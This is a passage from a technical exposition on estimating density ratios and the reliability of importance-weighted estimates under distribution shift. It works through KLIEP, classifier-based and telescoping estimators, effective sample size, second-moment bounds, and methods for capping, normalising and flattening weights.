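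The usual training objective is the *logistic loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The probabilities themselves must be accurate, which is a stricter requirement than predicting the labels correctly. With equal sample sizes, a probability of 0.99 implies a ratio of 99 and a probability of 0.995 implies a ratio of 199, so small errors near 1 cause large errors in the ratio. The theory is also limited, because proofs for classifier-based estimators typically assume that the ratio has a particular parametric form, as Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*.

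### How the methods compare

Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori showed that all four methods fit the ratio by minimising a *Bregman divergence*, one of a family of distance measures each defined by a different convex function. The methods therefore differ mainly in which errors they penalise most, and in practice their settings can matter more than the choice of method.

Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues tested three of them on nine benchmark data sets, each time with 100 labelled source cases and 500 target inputs. They created the shift by favouring target cases with a high value on one randomly chosen coordinate. The table shows the final predictor's average error on target cases, relative to the error when training without weights.

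| How the weights were estimated | Relative target error |
|---|---|
| Two density estimates, divided | 1.07 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 0.3 | 0.98 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 1 | 1.20 |
| Classifier, width from cross-validation | 1.06 |
| KLIEP, width from cross-validation | 0.94 |

KLIEP lowered the error on every data set, by 1% to 14%. The classifier's results ranged from 8% better than using no weights to 30% worse. An average gain of 6% is modest. Changing only the kernel width moved kernel mean matching from slightly helpful to harmful. Its result at width 0.01 is what we would expect if the weights were nearly equal.

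In a more recent comparison with the opposite result, Enabe and Provasi estimated ratios between early and late customers of a Portuguese bank (46 features) and between five pairs of US states in census data (147 features). They measured how uneven the weights were by the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of unweighted cases equivalent to the weighted sample. At default settings, KLIEP and the kernel least-squares method produced effective sample sizes of about 97% of the actual sample size, so their weights were almost constant and corrected almost nothing. The weights from a logistic regression classifier gave 9% to 28%. The true ratios are unknown, so this doesn't prove the classifier right, but the kernel methods clearly failed to find a shift that a simple logistic regression detected. Enabe and Provasi deliberately did not tune the kernel widths, so the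 result is stronger evidence against the default settings than against the methods themselves.

### When the samples barely overlap

If the two samples are so different that a classifier separates them perfectly, the classifier learns almost nothing about the density ratio. If it gives every target case odds of a million to one, its average loss on those cases is about one millionth. With odds of a billion to one, the loss is about one billionth. Changing the estimated ratio by a factor of 1,000 therefore changes the loss by less than 0.000001. Choosing between the two estimates requires knowing how often source cases turn up among the target cases, and a sample of 10,000 will probably contain no such cases.

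Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann called this the *density chasm* in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020). They found that it appears once the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeds about 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms). At 20 nats, log r averages 20 over the target, which corresponds to a ratio of about 485 million. To rule out other causes, they tested two bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and one millionth, using a classifier of exactly the right form with only one adjustable parameter. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far off. Over the range they tested, the sample size had to grow exponentially to reduce the error linearly.

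*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the density chasm as a case of thin overlap. The ratio exists, but the inputs needed to estimate it are exponentially rare in both samples.

Transforming the inputs first does not solve the problem. An invertible transformation leaves the density ratio unchanged, but it cannot bring the two distributions closer together (*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, 2023).

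Rhodes and colleagues instead divided the gap into stages. They inserted intermediate distributions p₁, …, p_K between target and source and wrote the ratio as a product:

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\frac{q(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\cdots\frac{p_K(x)}{p(x)}.$$

A ratio of 485 million then becomes, for example, ten factors of about 7.4, each of which a classifier can estimate from a moderate sample. The intermediate distributions need no formula, only samples:

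1. Pair each target input x′ at random with a source input x.
2. For stage k, mix the two as √(1 − aₖ²) x′ + aₖ x, with aₖ rising from 0 to 1. For discrete inputs, copy a growing share of the coordinates from x instead.
3. Train a classifier to tell each stage from the next. The classifiers can share most of one neural network.
4. To estimate the ratio at an input, evaluate all the stage ratios at that input and multiply them.

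On the bell-curve problem, the staged method did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. In a test with up to 320 coordinates, the single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats, while the staged estimate stayed accurate up to 80 nats. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, using anywhere from 5 to 30 stages gave similar results, and the way of mixing the inputs mattered more. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) describes a later version by Choi and colleagues with infinitely many stages, which removes the need to choose a number and improved performance.

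The justification has a gap, because each classifier trains only on samples from its own two stages, yet step 4 applies all of them to every input. Rhodes and colleagues saw no harm from this but called for a deeper analysis. Their experiments concerned statistical dependence and models of images, not reweighting. Even an accurate estimate of the ratio may not help with reweighting, because if the exact ratio ran into the hundreds of millions, it would put nearly all the weight on a handful of cases.

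### Ratios without an upper limit

A density ratio can be unbounded even when the populations overlap well. For example, the simulated ratio exp(x₁ − ½) is usually moderate but has no maximum. Kernel methods fit bounded functions, so they cannot match such a ratio everywhere.

Liu and colleagues estimate a different quantity first, the *relative density ratio*, which compares the target with a mixture of the two populations:

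$$\phi(x)=\frac{q(x)}{(1-a)\,p(x)+a\,q(x)}=\frac{r(x)}{a\,r(x)+1-a},\qquad r(x)=\frac{(1-a)\,\phi(x)}{1-a\,\phi(x)}.$$

The relative ratio never exceeds 1/a. In the running example with a = ½, it is 1.5 for hard inputs and 2/3 for easy ones, and the second formula converts these back to r = 3 and r = 0.5. Earlier work mostly used the relative ratio as a stable substitute for r, which changes the quantity being estimated, whereas Liu and colleagues convert it back to r. The conversion magnifies errors when the relative ratio is near 1/a. When a = ½, for example, a relative ratio of 1.90 gives r = 19, and one of 1.95 gives r = 39. Liu and colleagues therefore cap the estimate before converting it, and raise the cap as the sample grows.

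They proved that the estimate's error shrinks at a rate that depends on how smooth φ is and how heavy the upper tail of r is. If the mth moment of r is finite, the exponent in the rate is 1 − 4/m times its ideal value, so the guarantee is informative only if some moment above the fourth is finite. In the least smooth case covered, with all moments finite, the error falls roughly as n to the power −1/4, so halving it takes sixteen times as many inputs. To make a later weighted regression nearly as accurate as it would be with known weights, the number of unlabelled inputs must grow as the square of the number of labelled cases. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled cases would require a million unlabelled inputs from each population. Unlabelled inputs are often easy to collect, but a hospital with 5,000 patients cannot supply a million of them.

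Neural networks can represent more complicated ratios, but the theory for them is still developing. Liu and colleagues review three results. Feng and colleagues (2024) cap the ratio and fit it by least squares. Their analysis assumes the capped ratio is smooth, in a sense that changes with the sample size, and Xu and colleagues (2025) relax this assumption. Zheng and colleagues (2026) estimate the logarithm of the ratio, assuming the ratio never comes close to zero. All three results bound the average error over repeated samples, rather than giving a bound that holds with high probability for a single sample.

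### Forcing the moments to match

Enabe and Provasi train a network on the least-squares objective with added constraints. The weights must average 1 over the source, and the weighted source averages of chosen features must equal their averages over the target. During training, a multiplier on each violation grows as long as the violation persists, and a squared penalty discourages large violations immediately.

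Enabe and Provasi first tested the method where the true ratio is known, with 10,000 inputs from a standard normal source and 10,000 from a target shifted by 0.5. Even without constraints, the fitted weights averaged 1 and reproduced the target averages of x and x² to within sampling error. But their root-mean-square distance from the true ratio was 0.127, well above the limit of 0.05 set in advance. Requiring the weights to average 1 cut the distance to 0.094, and also requiring them to match the target averages of x and x² cut it to 0.080, still above the limit. Making the multiplier for the constraint on the average weight adjust ten times faster caused the fit to collapse or explode.

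The unconstrained network had come closer, to 0.065, near step 200 of its 2,000 training steps, before it began to fit noise in the sample. Stopping early might therefore have helped more than the constraints, but this part of the test used a single training run.

With larger shifts, the network underestimated the largest weights. When the target mean was 2, the fitted weights gave an effective sample size of 4.3% of the actual sample size, but the true figure was 1.8%. Judging the overlap from the fitted weights would therefore have overstated it.

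On the census data, training with the network's weights reduced the error in predicting income by 1.4% to 5.9% for four pairs of states but increased it for the fifth, Florida to Alaska. The network also beat the classifier-based weights on five of the six real data sets, but that comparison used the best of three versions of the network each time, which favours the network.

### Checking a fitted ratio

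We can check a fitted ratio in two ways without knowing the true one. Its average over source inputs should be 1, and weighted source averages of features should equal the target averages. The penalised least-squares weights from the running example, 0.44 and 2, fail the first check because they average 0.76. Dividing both by 0.76 corrects the average, but hard inputs then make up 53% of the weighted sample instead of the target's 60%. Weights of 0.75 and 2 average exactly 1 but fail the second check, because hard inputs make up only 40% of the weighted sample.

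Small discrepancies are normal. The true weights in the example have a standard deviation of 1, so their average over 1,000 source inputs has a standard error of about 0.03, and an average between 0.94 and 1.06 is unremarkable. The check should use inputs that were not used for fitting. A method that forces averages to match will match them on its own sample even if the ratio is wrong, so checking features that were not among the constraints is also worthwhile.

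The features to check first are those that affect the outcome. If the average loss at each input is a weighted sum of the matched features, the weighted estimate of the target loss is right on average, even if the ratio is wrong at many inputs. In Enabe and Provasi's tests, for example, the loss was proportional to x², one of the matched features, and all 100 weighted estimates agreed with the true target loss within the margins set in advance. If the loss had depended on x in some other way, errors in the ratio could have biased the estimates.

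To compare two fitted ratios over all inputs, one can compute the least-squares objective for each on held-out data from both populations. This objective differs from half the squared distance to the true ratio only by a constant, so the closer fit has the lower score on average. The same score could have shown when to stop training the network above. It ranks the candidates but doesn't measure how far the best one is from the true ratio.

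Matching can also expose a lack of overlap. If no patient in a trial was older than 70 and the average age in the target population is 75, no non-negative weights that average 1 can raise the trial's weighted average age to 75.

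## Why large shifts make weighted estimates unreliable

A weighted estimate can be far from the truth even if every weight is exactly right. The reweighting identity only guarantees that the estimate is right on average over many possible samples. A single sample may contain too few or too many of the cases that carry most of the total weight, and these cases become rarer as the shift grows. We assume for now that the weights are known, to separate this problem from errors in the ratio.

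### The variance of a weighted mean

Write W for the weight of a recorded case, which may be the density ratio, the policy ratio or their product. The estimate is the average of W times the reward y over n independent records, and it averages out to the value V that we want. Its variance is the variance of a single term divided by n:

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac1n\Big(\mathbb{E}[W^2y^2]-V^2\Big).$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this is at most E[W²]/n. The average squared weight, or *second moment of the weights*, therefore limits how noisy the estimate can be. To see its typical effect, suppose that rewards have the same mean μ and variance σ² for every kind of case. Then

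$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac1n\Big(\mathbb{E}[W^2]\,\sigma^2+\big(\mathbb{E}[W^2]-1\big)\mu^2\Big).$$

An average of n rewards collected directly from the target would have variance σ²/n, and the first term is that variance multiplied by E[W²]. The other term arises because the weights in a sample do not average exactly 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n mostly removes this term. Without it, n weighted cases give an estimate about as precise as n/E[W²] direct ones.

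In the running example, the second moment of the weights for the input shift is 2, as calculated earlier. For the policy change, half of the records have weight 2 and half have weight 0, so it is 0.5 × 2² = 2. For both changes together, it is 0.4 × 1² + 0.1 × 6² = 4. A log of n cases is therefore worth about n/2 cases under either change alone and n/4 under both. The hard inputs on which the coin picked b make up a tenth of the log but contribute 3.6 of the 4.

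These are rules of thumb. If each reward is a success or a failure, one weighted record has variance 2.16 − 0.66² = 1.72, compared with 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.22 for a case observed directly under the new policy on the new mix. A log of 1,000 records then gives a standard error of 0.042, which is as precise as about 130 direct cases, rather than the 250 the rules of thumb suggest. Dividing by the sum of the weights raises the equivalent number to about 210. It remains below 250 because the heavily weighted cases also have the least predictable rewards.

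The reweighting identity implies that the second moment of the density ratio, which is the source average of r², equals the target average of r. In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 2. The second moment is therefore large when cases drawn from the target are, on average, much more common in the target than in the source.

### Shifted and narrowed bell curves

Suppose that every coordinate of a source input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently of the others, and that the target is the same except that its mean has moved by a vector d. Dividing the two densities gives r(x) = exp(d·x − |d|²/2), where |d|² is the sum of the squared shifts. The average of exp(2d·x) over the source is exp(2|d|²), so

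$$\mathbb{E}_p[r^2]=e^{-|d|^2}\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{2d\cdot x}\big]=e^{-|d|^2}\,e^{2|d|^2}=e^{|d|^2}.$$

| Shift of the target mean | \|d\|² | Second moment | Rough worth of 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation in one coordinate | 1 | 2.7 | 37,000 |
| Half a standard deviation in each of ten | 2.5 | 12 | 8,200 |
| One standard deviation in each of ten | 10 | 22,000 | 5 |

Shifts in independent coordinates add up in the exponent, so each one multiplies the second moment of the weights. A shift of half a standard deviation multiplies it by only 1.28, but ten such shifts multiply it by 12. Slight differences between a hospital's patients and a trial's on many characteristics can therefore increase the second moment more than a large difference in age alone. *Importance Sampling* (2015) connects the second moment's growth with dimension to a gradual breakdown of overlap.

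The ratio has no upper limit in any of these cases, but that alone does not make a weighted estimate unreliable. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two bell curves of equal width whose means differ by 0.05. The huge ratios occur only at inputs that are extremely rare in both populations, and the ratio's second moment is only 1.0025.

A difference in spread can do more harm. Let both distributions have mean 0, and let the source's standard deviation be s times the target's. The second moment is then

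$$\mathbb{E}_p[r^2]=\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{2s^2-1}}\qquad\text{if } s>\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx 0.71,$$

and infinite otherwise. Far from the centre, the squared ratio grows faster than the source density shrinks once s falls below 0.71. A source twice as wide as the target gives a second moment of 1.5, whereas a source half as wide gives an infinite one. Overlap, in the sense that the source can produce every input, holds in both cases.

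### Guarantees from the second moment

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, studied this problem because reweighting seemed natural but sometimes failed in practice. They assumed the weights were known and related their second moment to the *Rényi divergences*, a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another, indexed by order. The divergence of order 1 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the divergence of infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio. The second moment is the exponential of the divergence of order 2. Because the divergences never decrease as the order rises, the second moment lies between the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the largest ratio.

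Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the ratio never exceeds M. For a fixed predictor, Cortes and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true target loss exceeds its weighted estimate from n cases by at most

$$\frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_p[r^2]\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The formula divides the largest ratio, M, by n, but it takes the square root of the second moment divided by n, so the second moment matters more in large samples. With M = 1,000, a second moment of 4, n = 100,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 0.035. A standard bound that uses only M gives about 4, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

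If the ratio is unbounded but its second moment is finite, Cortes and colleagues still proved an error bound that holds for all predictors in a suitably limited class at once. The bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes about six times as many cases instead of four. The slower rate may come from the method of proof. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proved that the error in the weighted proportion of cases scoring below a threshold shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n exactly when the second moment is finite, regardless of the largest ratio. With an infinite second moment, the error can still shrink, but more slowly. For example, if the chance of a ratio above t falls roughly as t^(−1.5), and the scores are unrelated to the ratio among the most extreme cases, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), and halving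 it takes eight times as many cases.

Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound. If the class contains a predictor that is wrong everywhere, then under mild conditions, with at least a small fixed probability, some predictor's weighted loss is off by √((E[r²] − 1)/4n) or more. For a predictor that is always wrong, the weighted loss is the average of the weights, which should be 1 but varies from sample to sample. The bound is less general than it looks, because dividing by the sum of the weights would remove this error completely.

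In their experiment, the weighted classifier did much better when the second moment of the weights was finite than when it was infinite. The target was an equal mixture of two bell curves in the plane, centred on (0, 0) and (0, 2), and the source was a mixture centred on (0, 0) and (2, 0). Points inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin were positive and all others negative, and the classifier had to be a straight line touching that circle. When the source curves were 0.75 times as wide as the target curves, above the 0.71 threshold for a finite second moment, the classifier's error fell quickly as the training set grew. When they were 0.3 times as wide, below the threshold, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points and varied a great deal over 40 runs. (The article prints the ratio of the widths both ways round, but its derivation requires the source to be the narrower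 distribution.)

In a more extreme case from the same article, the source has standard deviation 1 and the target has standard deviation 10, both centred on 0. The source covers only the middle of the target. The most extreme of 10,000 source inputs will typically be about 4 from the centre, and more than two thirds of the target lies further out than that. An input at 4 has a weight of about 275, while one at 0 has a weight of 0.1. A few extreme inputs therefore dominate the weighted sample, yet they provide no information about most of the target.

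### How many cases are enough

The variance is an average over all possible samples, including rare ones that contain an enormous weight, so an estimate can have a huge variance and still be close to the truth nearly every time. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018) therefore asked how large the sample size n must be for the estimate to be close with high probability, in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*.

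Their proof splits the target at some ratio a. The part where r is at most a contributes a typical error of at most about √(a/n) for rewards between 0 and 1, which is small when n is much larger than a. Since r averages 1 over the source, a source case has a ratio above a with probability at most 1/a, so a sample much smaller than a will probably contain no such case. The estimate then misses the part of the target where r exceeds a. So n must be large compared with the ratio at nearly all target cases.

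If log r is nearly constant over the target, its typical value is its average, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source to the target. The required sample size is then roughly

$$n\approx\exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big)=\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_q[\log r(x)]\big).$$

More precisely, if log r typically varies by s around its average L over the target, a sample size of exp(L + O(s)) is enough and one of exp(L − O(s)) is too small. Chatterjee and Diaconis use coin tosses to illustrate how this differs from a sample size based on the variance. The source is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is the same count for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Here exp(L) is about 3,700, while the second moment of r is about 2.8 million.

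*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes gaps between the second moment of the weights and the Kullback–Leibler divergence to rare, very large weights. These weights dominate the second moment but affect the divergence less, because it averages the logarithm of the weights.

The factor exp(O(s)) can be large. For the target whose mean moves by one standard deviation in each of ten coordinates, log r has mean 5 and standard deviation 3.2 over the target. With n = exp(5), or 148 cases, half of the target has a ratio larger than n. With 10,000 cases the share is 9%, and with 100,000 it is 2%. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) considered sequences of problems in which the distributions may change as n grows. They proved that the estimate converges if and only if the ratio at a random target case, divided by n, goes to zero.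 If log r can fluctuate by arbitrarily many times its typical fluctuation s, then log n must exceed the divergence by an amount that grows faster than s for the estimate to converge.

Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, turned the same idea into a sample size for a given accuracy. They define the *coverage* at M as the share of the target where the ratio is at least M. Adding up the coverage at all levels from 0 to M gives the *integrated coverage*, which is the target average of r with every value above M replaced by M. To estimate a total weight to within a fraction ε, one finds the M at which

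$$\frac1M\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\min(r(x),M)\big]=\varepsilon,$$

and needs about M/ε cases, up to a constant factor. They prove that this many cases are enough, and that for some pairs of distributions no method can manage with fewer. They also extend the sufficient condition to the ordinary weighted mean of a bounded positive reward, with coverage measured on a version of the target that counts each case in proportion to its reward. A part of the target where rewards are near zero then hardly matters, however large its ratio.

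The second-moment rule follows as a special case. Capping r at M cannot raise its average, so the integrated coverage is never more than the second moment. Setting M to the second moment divided by ε is therefore enough, and the required n is at most about E[r²]/ε². If the ratio has a long tail, the cap can lower the average a lot, so fewer cases are needed.

The table below compares the three measures for an accuracy of 10%, ignoring constant factors. Its last row uses an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, in which the source is spread evenly over 10,000 inputs and the target puts about half its probability on one of them. The ratio is about 5,000 for that input and 0.5 for all others.

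| Shift | Exponential of the KL divergence | Sample size from coverage | Second moment / ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, inputs only | 1.5 | 200 | 200 |
| One standard deviation in each of ten coordinates | 148 | 280,000 | 2.2 million |
| Half of the target on one rare input | 50 | 250,000 | 250,000 |

For the ten coordinates, the second moment overstates the required sample size by a factor of about eight, partly because it includes ratios so large that they hardly ever matter. For the rare input, the second moment is accurate and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is misleading, because log r is either −0.7 or 8.5 and its average of 3.9 describes neither case. A sample of 50, or even 1,000, will probably miss half of the target distribution. Block and Shetty show more generally that if we know only an upper bound on the divergence, the sample size that guarantees accuracy ε grows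 exponentially in that bound *divided by ε*.

In some problems, the second moment of the weights and the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence give similar estimates of how many cases are needed. In *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020) took the source to be a set of prior beliefs about five unknown quantities, and the target to be the beliefs after measuring them with noise of size γ. As γ shrinks, both measures grow in proportion to γ⁻⁵. In simulations with 400 repetitions each, the largest weight's share of the total grew when the number of cases increased as γ⁻⁴, and shrank when it increased as γ⁻⁶. Halving the measurement noise therefore requires about 32 times as many cases.

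### Reading an effective sample size

People usually judge the weights by the effective sample size, (ΣW)²/ΣW², computed from the recorded cases. Dividing the numerator and denominator by n² shows that it estimates n/E[W²] when the weights average 1. In the running example with both corrections, 1,000 typical records have an effective sample size of 1,000²/4,000 = 250.

*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes two alternatives to the usual formula, both computed from the weights after dividing them by their sum. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the entropy of these normalized weights, and a stricter measure is 1 divided by the largest one. On the same 1,000 records, they give about 340 and 167. Of the distance measures above, perplexity corresponds to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual formula to the second moment, and the stricter measure to the largest ratio.

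The usual formula for effective sample size is only an approximation. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces it to a 1992 report by Augustine Kong. Kong wanted to estimate n times the ratio of the variance of a direct average to the variance of the weighted one. To get a formula that contains only the weights, the derivation ignores the bias from dividing by the sum of the weights and drops a remainder term that involves the outcomes. The result always lies between 1 and n, even when the weighted average has infinite variance and the true value is 0. The true value can also exceed n, because weighted data can be more informative than direct data if the source contains more of the cases that matter most.

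Elvira and colleagues tested the formula by estimating the mean of a normal distribution using samples from another of equal width but a different centre. The formula overstated the true effective sample size at every shift they tried, and the overstatement grew with the shift. For large samples and a shift of d standard deviations, the formula gives n/exp(d²), but the true value is smaller by a factor of 1 + d². At one standard deviation, the true value is 18% of n instead of 37%, and at two it is 0.4% instead of 1.8%. When the source had the same centre as the target but was somewhat wider, the true value was larger than n.

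The variance of a weighted estimate depends on which outcomes have the heavy weights. Suppose that 90% of target cases are successes and we estimate that share by dividing the weighted successes by the total weight. Pournaderi's variance formula multiplies the squared weight of a success by (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and that of a failure by 0.9² = 0.81. Estimates from two logs with the same effective sample size can therefore have variances that differ by a factor of up to about 80, depending on whether the heavy cases are mostly successes or mostly failures.

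A more serious problem is that the formula uses only the weights in the sample. In the example where half of the target falls on one input in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 records has a 90% chance of missing that input. If it does, every recorded weight is 0.5 and the formula gives an effective sample size of 1,000, the maximum. But the true second moment of the weights is about 2,500, so the records are worth less than one direct case. If the rare input appears once, the effective sample size drops to 1.2.

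The error may not be visible in the estimate or its standard error. Suppose the success rate is 90% on ordinary inputs and 30% on the rare one, which makes up half of the target, so the true target value is 60%. If the sample misses the rare input, the plain weighted mean will be around 45%, because half of the target is missing. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead gives around 90%, the success rate on ordinary inputs. In both cases the weighted rewards vary little, so the estimated standard error is small. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, found the same pattern when simulating rare events. With a badly chosen source and too small a sample, the simulation can produce many cases with moderate ratios and a small sample variance without reaching the region where the ratio is huge. They proved that, in large problems of this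 kind, the estimate settles near the probability of a smaller event, made up of the outcomes that the sample can reach.

Chatterjee and Diaconis used the coin tosses to demonstrate the problem, with a reward that was always 1, so that the right answer was 1. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small for sample sizes up to a million and did not reliably indicate the actual error. This happens because a fair coin gives 70 or more heads only about 4 times in 100,000, while more than half of the target distribution's probability lies there. With 1,000 draws, the highest count will typically be about 66, and only about a fifth of the target's probability lies at or below it. They also proved that the estimated variance falls below any chosen tolerance with high probability by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however far apart the distributions are. Their upper bound on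 that sample size is around 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem is more an objection in principle than a description of real data.

They proposed instead to measure the expected share of the largest weight in the total, and to trust the estimate only if this share is small, say below 0.01. This test detected the problem in the coin example, and they proved that the expected share must be small whenever the estimate has converged. But they also used the example of the single rare input to show that the test can fail, since the largest share among 1,000 equal weights is only 0.001. Computing the expected share also requires drawing many fresh samples, which is possible in a simulation but not with a fixed log.

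In the rare-input example, the weights average 0.5 instead of 1, which is a warning sign. This check works only if we know the ratio's absolute scale and have not forced the weights to average 1 or divided them by their sum. Enabe and Provasi also point out that a fitted ratio can match all the chosen target averages and still be very large at a few rare source inputs.

A sample of target inputs provides a better check, because the cases that are rare in the log are common there. The second moment of the density ratio equals its average over the target, so we can estimate it by averaging the ratio over target inputs, without needing their outcomes. In the rare-input example, about 10 of 20 target inputs would have a ratio of 5,000, and the average of about 2,500 would reveal the problem. We can also count how many target inputs have a ratio above n, the quantity in Beh and colleagues' condition.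 For the combined weight, we draw an action from the target policy at each target input and evaluate the product of the two ratios. If the density ratio is estimated, this check can still make the weighted estimate look more reliable than it is, because the fitted model may underestimate the largest ratios, as Enabe and Provasi's network did.

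## Reducing variance by normalising, capping or flattening weights

If the correct weights make an estimate too noisy, we can use different ones. Suppose that we replace the weight W of each record with some other non-negative number u. The average of u times the reward then has bias E[(u − W)y], and for rewards between 0 and 1 its variance is at most E[u²]/n. Shrinking the largest weights lowers the variance but moves u away from W. More data reduces the variance and leaves the bias where it was. Cortes and colleagues proved an error bound of this kind for training with any replacement weights, with one term for the bias and another that grows with the second moment of u. (A model of the outcomes can also cut the variance, and off-policy evaluation often uses one for that purpose.)

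In the running example, the combined weight is 1 for easy inputs where the coin picked a (40% of the log), 6 for hard inputs where the coin picked b (10%), and 0 for everything else. The true value is 0.66.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

*Self-normalisation* divides the weighted rewards by the total weight instead of by n:

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i W_i\,y_i}{\sum_i W_i}.$$

In a log of 1,000 records we expect 100 of the heavily weighted hard cases, but chance might give 80 or 120. If everything else turns out exactly as expected, dividing by n gives an estimate of 0.60 with 80 hard cases and 0.72 with 120. Dividing by the total weight gives 0.682 and 0.643, which are closer together because extra hard cases raise the denominator as well as the numerator.

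The estimate is biased because the errors in those two figures don't quite cancel. One is 0.022 too high and the other is 0.017 too low. In large samples the bias is about −E[W²(y − V)]/n, which is 0.48/n in the example. With 1,000 records the bias is about 0.0005, while normalising reduces the standard error from 0.042 to 0.032. The method has no parameter to tune, needs the weights only up to a constant factor, and always gives an estimate within the range of the recorded rewards.

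The normalised estimate isn't always steadier, though. Suppose that b never succeeded on hard inputs. The heavily weighted records would then add nothing to the numerator, so their number would not affect the plain weighted average. It would still affect the normalised estimate through the denominator, making its variance about 2.7 times that of the plain average. Normalising reduces variance when the heavily weighted cases have rewards of ordinary size, but can increase it when their rewards are close to zero.

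Normalising also doesn't help when the log is far from the target. Cortes and colleagues consider two bell curves of equal width whose centres are far apart relative to the sample size. Nearly all the weights are then negligible, so the plain weighted estimates of the probabilities of an event and its complement are both close to zero. Normalising makes the two estimates add up to 1, but the largest weight is greater than all the others combined, so a single record largely determines the result.

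### Capping

*Capping*, also called clipping or truncation, replaces W with min(W, c) for some limit c. If rewards are never negative, capping can only bias the estimate downward, because it only reduces weights. In the example, a cap of 3 halves the weight of the hard cases, and the estimate becomes 0.36 + 0.1 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.51.

The capped weights average 0.7. Dividing the capped estimate by that average gives 0.73, which is too high instead of too low. Easy inputs now have 57% of the total weight and hard ones 43%, so the normalised estimate is exactly right for a population with that mix, but the target is 40% easy and 60% hard.

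People often set the cap at a round number or at a percentile of the weights. One can also derive it. For rewards between 0 and 1, the variance of the capped average is at most c/n and its bias is at most E[W²]/(4c). The sum of the variance bound and the squared bias bound is smallest at

$$c=\tfrac12\,\big(\mathbb{E}[W^2]\big)^{2/3}\,n^{1/3}.$$

The cap should therefore rise with the sample size. In the example, where the second moment is 4, the formula gives a cap of 12.6 for 1,000 records. This is above the largest weight, so no cap is needed. Under the formula, a cap is needed only with fewer than about 108 records. However, the formula depends on the second moment of the weights, which is hard to estimate in the cases where capping is tempting.

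Cortes and colleagues object that users pick the threshold arbitrarily and that the large weights may be the ones that matter. They tested capping on their problem with the mixtures of bell curves, in the version where the second moment is finite. Capping made no difference until it reached the largest 1% of the weights, and then it only made the classifier worse. They expect capping to help more when large weights come from errors in estimating the ratio than when they are genuine. Their weights were known exactly, so they tested capping where it should help least. When the ratio is estimated, a value of 5,000 may well be a mistake, and capping it would then reduce the error.

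An alternative is to sort the weights into groups of equal size and give every case the average weight of its group. Having one case per group gives full weighting, and having a single group gives no weighting. Unlike capping, averaging leaves the total weight unchanged. When the number of groups was chosen by cross-validation, the classifier's error fell faster as the training set grew than it did with the full weights.

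### Flattening and relative ratios

*Flattening* raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, usually followed by normalising. At power ½, the example's weights of 1 and 6 become 1 and 2.45, and the estimate is

$$\frac{0.4\times 1\times 0.9+0.1\times 2.45\times 0.5}{0.4\times 1+0.1\times 2.45}=0.75.$$

As the power approaches 0, all the non-zero weights become equal and the estimate rises to 0.82. This is the target policy's value on the source population, so the correction for the change in inputs has gone completely. (The correction for the policy survives here only because the coin gave both actions the same chance on every input.)

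Flattening the density ratio r = q/p to r^λ gives the correct weights, up to a constant, for a population between the source p and the target q, because r^λ × p = q^λ × p^(1−λ). If the source and target are bell curves of equal width whose means differ by d, the population in between is a bell curve whose mean has moved λd from the source towards the target, so a power of ½ corrects for half of the shift.

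The relative density ratio, introduced earlier as a step towards estimating r, can also serve as the weight. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues, 2011) proposed fitting this ratio instead of the ordinary one. Its denominator is a mixture of the two populations, with a share α from the target, so it acts as a smooth cap at 1/α. Cases with different ratios keep different weights, whereas a hard cap gives every case with a ratio above c the same weight. In the example, multiplying the relative ratio by the policy ratio and normalising gives 0.76 with α = ½ and 0.68 with α = 0.1. Without normalising, α = ½ gives 0.63, which looks better than 0.76 only because the weights average 0.83 and that shortfall happens to offset the excess of easy inputs.

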